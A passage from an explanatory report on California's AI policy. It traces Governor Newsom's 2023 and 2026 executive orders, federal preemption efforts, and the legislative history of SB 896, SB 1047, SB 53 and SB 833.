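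California's rules did not depend on Biden's order, so the revocation had no legal effect on them. The state issued its new contract terms a month later. Trump did not revoke the NIST framework, but his July 2025 AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Several requirements in the federal rules on AI use survived the revocation. On April 3, 2025, the budget office replaced Biden's memoranda with M-25-21, on use, and M-25-22, on purchasing. Both emphasize faster adoption, but M-25-21 kept the chief AI officers and the public inventories. It merged the categories for rights and safety into one, "high-impact AI." Systems in that category still need testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply.

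M-25-22 told agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to favor American AI. It also barred vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025, requires any language model that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. California has no equivalent requirement.

### The effort to override state AI laws

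The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have also tried to override, or preempt, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision that July.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. He also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws without overriding states' own purchasing and use of AI or their lawful rules on child safety and data centers.

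This exemption would protect nearly everything in Newsom's 2023 order, which governs only the state's own conduct. The exemption applies only to the draft bill, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions, but those are much more likely to be aimed at laws that regulate companies.

The White House followed with a National Policy Framework for AI in March 2026. It repeated the call for a single national standard that would override "burdensome" state laws, according to *Executive Order N-5-26*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump. Congress does not appear to have passed such a standard by the fall. The governor's September 18 announcement, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), stated that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents. In it, Newsom asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as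 a minimum.

On November 18, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented recommendations for mandatory safety standards and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. An exemption for state purchasing would not protect these proposals, because they would bind developers.

### The March 2026 order

On March 30, 2026, Newsom issued another order to state agencies on purchasing, *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). Its recitals credit the 2023 order with guidelines, analysis of beneficial uses and several pilots, but omit the infrastructure analysis. The new order does not address infrastructure.

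The 2023 order led to rules about vendors' products, and the 2026 order's main addition is to address vendors' conduct. It gave two departments 120 days, until July 28, to recommend certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance. GovOps had the same deadline to recommend how the state could avoid contracts with companies that courts have found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

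These requests for recommendations did not change any contract by themselves. A certification would also depend on what a vendor chose to disclose about its policies, unless the state checked it. Other parts of the order were more concrete, requiring agencies within the same 120 days to give employees access to vetted generative AI tools, publish a guide to collecting less personal data, issue advice on watermarking AI-generated images and video, and develop a pilot service that helps residents with events such as starting a business or finding a job.

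Another provision came out of a federal dispute. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, a supply chain risk. The label followed a disagreement over contract clauses restricting military use of the company's AI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* (2026). Federal judge Rita Lin blocked the designation, as Akin Gump noted.

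Under Newsom's order, the state's chief information security officer must review any new federal designation of this kind. If the officer finds it improper, the state will issue guidance so that agencies can keep buying from the designated company. The word "new" suggests that the review does not cover Anthropic's existing designation, but California bought from Anthropic anyway. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (Governor of California, June 2026) described Claude as the first AI productivity tool available to all state agencies, and to cities and counties.

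Newsom presented the order as a direct response to the federal government. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* accuses the federal government of dismantling contracting standards and removing "basic protections for Americans." This overstates the contrast in at least one respect, since the 2025 federal memoranda kept many of Biden's safeguards for high-impact AI. But federal buyers require models to be ideologically neutral, while California wants vendors to explain how they prevent harmful bias. A company selling to both could find that a change made for one raises questions from the other.

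The 2026 order may also be easier to challenge than the 2023 one. States generally have wide freedom to choose their suppliers, but less when they use that choice to punish conduct. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred state purchases from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law. It held that Wisconsin was in effect regulating labor relations, which federal law already governed. A California ban on contractors found to have violated civil liberties could face a similar objection, especially if Congress passed a national AI law without a clear exemption for state purchasing.

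## The order's part in California's fights over AI bills

A later governor could revoke Newsom's order without the Legislature's approval. In January 2024, Senator Bill Dodd, whose SB 313 had stalled the year before, introduced SB 896 to put the order's main directives into statute. In StateScoop's *California 'AI Accountability Act' would watch state government, urge private regulations*, his press secretary called the order "a good framework" and said the bill "makes it all state law." Like the order, the bill required nothing of private companies.

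### SB 896

An early version of SB 896 went beyond the order. According to CalMatters' *SB 896*, it would have required agencies to evaluate the risks of any automated decision system before adopting it, including the older scoring software that the order didn't cover. Lawmakers had removed that requirement by July 2024, but the bill still included most of what was in the order.

The July version appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 896 (Dodd)* (2024). The committee's amendments gave the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, a role in writing the risk report, the purchasing and equity guidelines, and the staff training. Two advocacy groups, Oakland Privacy and Secure Justice, supported the bill, and no one had registered opposition.

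On August 19, lawmakers amended the bill again and removed most of it. The table compares the July version with the final text, the California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024).

| Subject | July 2024 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks report | Four agencies, including the privacy agency, produce and update it | CDT updates the existing report as needed |
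| Infrastructure analysis | Energy first, with the analysis going to the governor and the Legislature | All critical infrastructure, with only a summary for the Legislature |
| Purchasing guidelines, equity guidelines and contract terms | Required | Omitted |
| Inventory of high-risk uses | Due within 60 days of a request, with a senior manager responsible | Omitted |
| Test environments | Required | Omitted |
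| Staff training and criteria for effects on workers | Required | Omitted |
| Considering purchases; legal review | Required | Required |
| Disclosure of generative AI | All direct communications with people | Direct communications about government services and benefits |

The law kept two of the order's weakest directives, on considering purchases and on legal review, and dropped most of the firm ones. It mentions the state's policies on buying generative AI but does not require the state to have any, so the purchasing rules remain administrative policy, which the state can rewrite or withdraw without a vote.

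The main addition was a rule that an agency using generative AI to communicate directly with someone about services or benefits must say so and explain how to reach a human employee. The notice must appear at the start of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout a chatbot conversation or video, and be spoken at the beginning and end of a phone call. The law sets no penalty for leaving it out. It also doesn't explain what "directly" means, so it is unclear whether an employee who drafts a letter with Poppy and then edits it must include the notice.

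SB 896 passed both houses unanimously, according to the Citrus Heights Messenger's *Governor Signs Sen. Dodd's Generative AI Accountability Act* (2024). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. In *SB 896 Signing Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill "codifies several important aspects" of his order. This is accurate, but codifying several aspects is much less than Dodd's office had promised in January 2024.

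### SB 1047 and the veto

The same day, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at the companies his order did not regulate. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced it in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, the bill would have required developers to test whether a model could cause critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure or the creation of a biological weapon, and to put safeguards in place. It would also have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

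Two other duties were stronger. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats from models they controlled. They would also have had to be able to shut those models down.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. One sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose page on AI risk is cited in a footnote to Newsom's order. The opponents included several technology companies, Representative Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos 'well-intentioned' AI safety bill*. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had welcomed the order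 a year earlier, thanked Newsom for the veto and argued that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

Wiener had already responded to industry advice in August by dropping a proposed state Frontier Model Division and a perjury penalty, according to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024). Both houses then passed the bill by about three to one.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He accepted that the state might need its own rules, but said they had to rest on "empirical evidence and science." As examples, he cited guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and the infrastructure risk analyses under his September 2023 order.

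The order's analyses only weakly supported this argument. Cal OES had published no findings that lawmakers could compare with the bill. The analyses also concerned threats to California's infrastructure, so they could not replace tests on each new model. Newsom then wrote that "endeavors like these" had led to more than a dozen bills he had signed that month. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) lists the bills, but only its entry for SB 896 mentions the order. Many of the other bills deal with deepfakes, elections or performers' likenesses.

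### Whether deployment should decide the rules

Newsom's most specific objection was that SB 1047's standards did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

This is a sensible way to regulate some harms. Under California's purchasing rules, the same translation tool is low risk when used for public notices and high risk when used for clients' personal data. But SB 1047 was mainly about harms that depend on what a model can do. Someone looking for help with a biological weapon could ask a general-purpose chatbot that most customers use for routine office work. The developer is in the best position to test whether the model can give that help, and it has to do so before release, when it may not know who will use the model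 or for what.

Wiener replied that the veto message contradicted itself by saying the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far." That is not quite fair, because Newsom objected to measuring a model's danger by its size and cost, and a bad measure can miss dangerous small models while burdening harmless uses of large ones. Wiener's complaint about timing was stronger. He said the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while he could still change the bill.

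Another reply was that the bill would have put little burden on basic uses. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarized most of the required safeguards as having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That summary leaves out possible liability, which probably worried companies more than the paperwork.

Newsom also did not hold to this objection. A year later he signed SB 53, which regulates developers of frontier models regardless of how their customers use the models. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that the veto may have had a simpler explanation. He said officials could not predict the bill's effects and heard many people in the industry call it dangerous, so "maybe the safer step is just vetoing."

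### From the university partnership to SB 53

The order called for a partnership with UC Berkeley and Stanford that would include a joint summit. Newsom co-hosted the summit in May 2024 with leaders from universities, industry, civil society and government.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that three experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails." They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The governor's office said the project built on the partnership that followed the 2023 order. Chayes said she was honored to "continue the partnership," and Li mentioned the order by name.

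The group published a draft on March 18, 2025, and invited public comments, according to *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (California Governor's Office, 2025). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), followed in June. Of the 23 people it credits, 14 were at Stanford, five at Berkeley, and four at Carnegie, which the order had not mentioned.

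The group recommended basing policy on evidence and making developers more transparent, while protecting information that could create security risks. It also called for adverse event reporting, in which the government collects reports of AI failures that cause or could cause harm.

Wiener's SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, adopted much of this. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties, some of which apply only to large developers:

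- Publish a framework for managing the risks of frontier models.
- Publish a report before making a new frontier model available to others.
- Send Cal OES assessments of catastrophic risk.
- Report critical safety incidents to Cal OES.

The first two carry out the recommendation on transparency, and the fourth is a form of adverse event reporting. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from companies that break its rules. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the three experts said the law "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report. The law seems to go only part of the way. It doesn't require third-party audits or a "kill switch," both of which were in earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's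 *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. That leaves the state with limited means of verifying what companies tell it.

The law gave Cal OES a new position. Under the order, the office had worked with frontier companies that had no duty to cooperate. Developers now have to send it two kinds of information:

- **Incident reports.** A report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents.
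- **Risk summaries.** Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

Both go through a confidential portal on the office's Cybersecurity Integration Center web page. The public should eventually learn something from the incident reports. Cal OES must report to the Legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first report due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

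Two other bodies named in the 2023 order have duties under SB 53. CDT must recommend updates to the law each year, and a new consortium within GovOps must plan CalCompute, which Wiener carried over from SB 1047.

Some of the largest technology companies still spent millions on a late campaign against SB 53, according to Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. But the Economic Security Project, whose affiliate cosponsored both bills, pointed out that some AI companies backed it.

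### SB 833 and human oversight

SB 833, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, was more closely tied to the order's text. The order had asked only for recommendations on the subject. In the version of the bill that came before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, the findings cited both the 2023 order and the expert group's report.

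That version would also have required anyone whose conduct could materially affect the safety of critical infrastructure to report harmful AI events to Cal OES, within four hours if the danger was urgent and continuing. The fine for not reporting would have been at most $500 for every seven days. TechNet, a technology trade group, led the opposition and warned that the state might not keep the information secure. McNerney agreed to remove the reporting requirement, partly because it could conflict with other bills, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025).

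The rest of the bill applied only to state agencies. It would have required each agency to have people monitor and approve what the AI did, train oversight staff, and assess its systems every year for risks that included mass casualties. The committee's staff thought the amendments had met the industry's main concern. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0.

The bill failed anyway. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) for August 29, 2025, list it as a two-year bill, which meant lawmakers could return to it in 2026. The committee held it that year, according to its *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026). That hearing was the last chance for bills in the fiscal committees before the session ended, and the *Legislative Update* from CSAC, the association of California's counties, described the bills that did not advance as "effectively dead."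 The committee gave no reason for holding the bill, but it advanced another McNerney bill on AI standards at the same hearing, so it was not rejecting AI bills in general.

Newsom could have imposed much of SB 833 himself by executive order.

### A substitute for regulation or a first stage

The order may have helped Newsom resist binding rules. He could point to work already under way, sign a bill that bound only the state, and veto SB 1047, which would have bound companies. The best evidence for this interpretation is his veto message, in which he cited the order's analyses while arguing that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The chamber's support for both the order and the veto also fits this interpretation.

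This reading is mostly inference, however. Wiener and the bill's sponsors did not mention the order in their responses to the veto. Wiener complained that AI companies still faced "no binding restrictions," and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the technology industry's influence. Newsom might well have vetoed the bill even if he had had no order to cite.

The other reading is that the order was a first stage that built the relationships and institutions California later used to regulate developers. Newsom's office promoted this account, and Li and Chayes supported it when they described the expert group as a continuation of the partnership. All three had an interest in presenting the work as continuous. The table separates what the participants stated from what can only be inferred from the sequence of events.

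| Possible influence | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The order on SB 896 | The statute names the order | Documented |
| The order on the SB 1047 veto | Newsom cited the order's risk analyses | The citation is documented; any effect on his decision is inferred |
| The order on the expert group | The governor's office, Chayes and Li linked the group to the partnership | Documented, but only by participants |
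| The expert report on SB 53 | Newsom, the experts and a cosponsor's affiliate said so | Documented |
| The order on Cal OES's role in SB 53 | The office already worked with frontier companies on risk | Inferred |
| The order on SB 833 | The bill's findings cite the order | Documented |

The evidence for the second reading is stronger, but it is more about people than knowledge. When Newsom announced SB 53, he credited the expert report and mentioned neither the 2023 order nor the infrastructure analysis. He could also have appointed the same three experts without an existing partnership, because all of them were already prominent.

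SB 53 also draws heavily on SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Whistleblower protection, CalCompute and written safety plans were all in that bill before the expert group existed. The group probably did more to make a narrower version acceptable to Newsom than to supply its content. Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and for "working with us to refine the legislation," help Wiener said he had not received in 2024.
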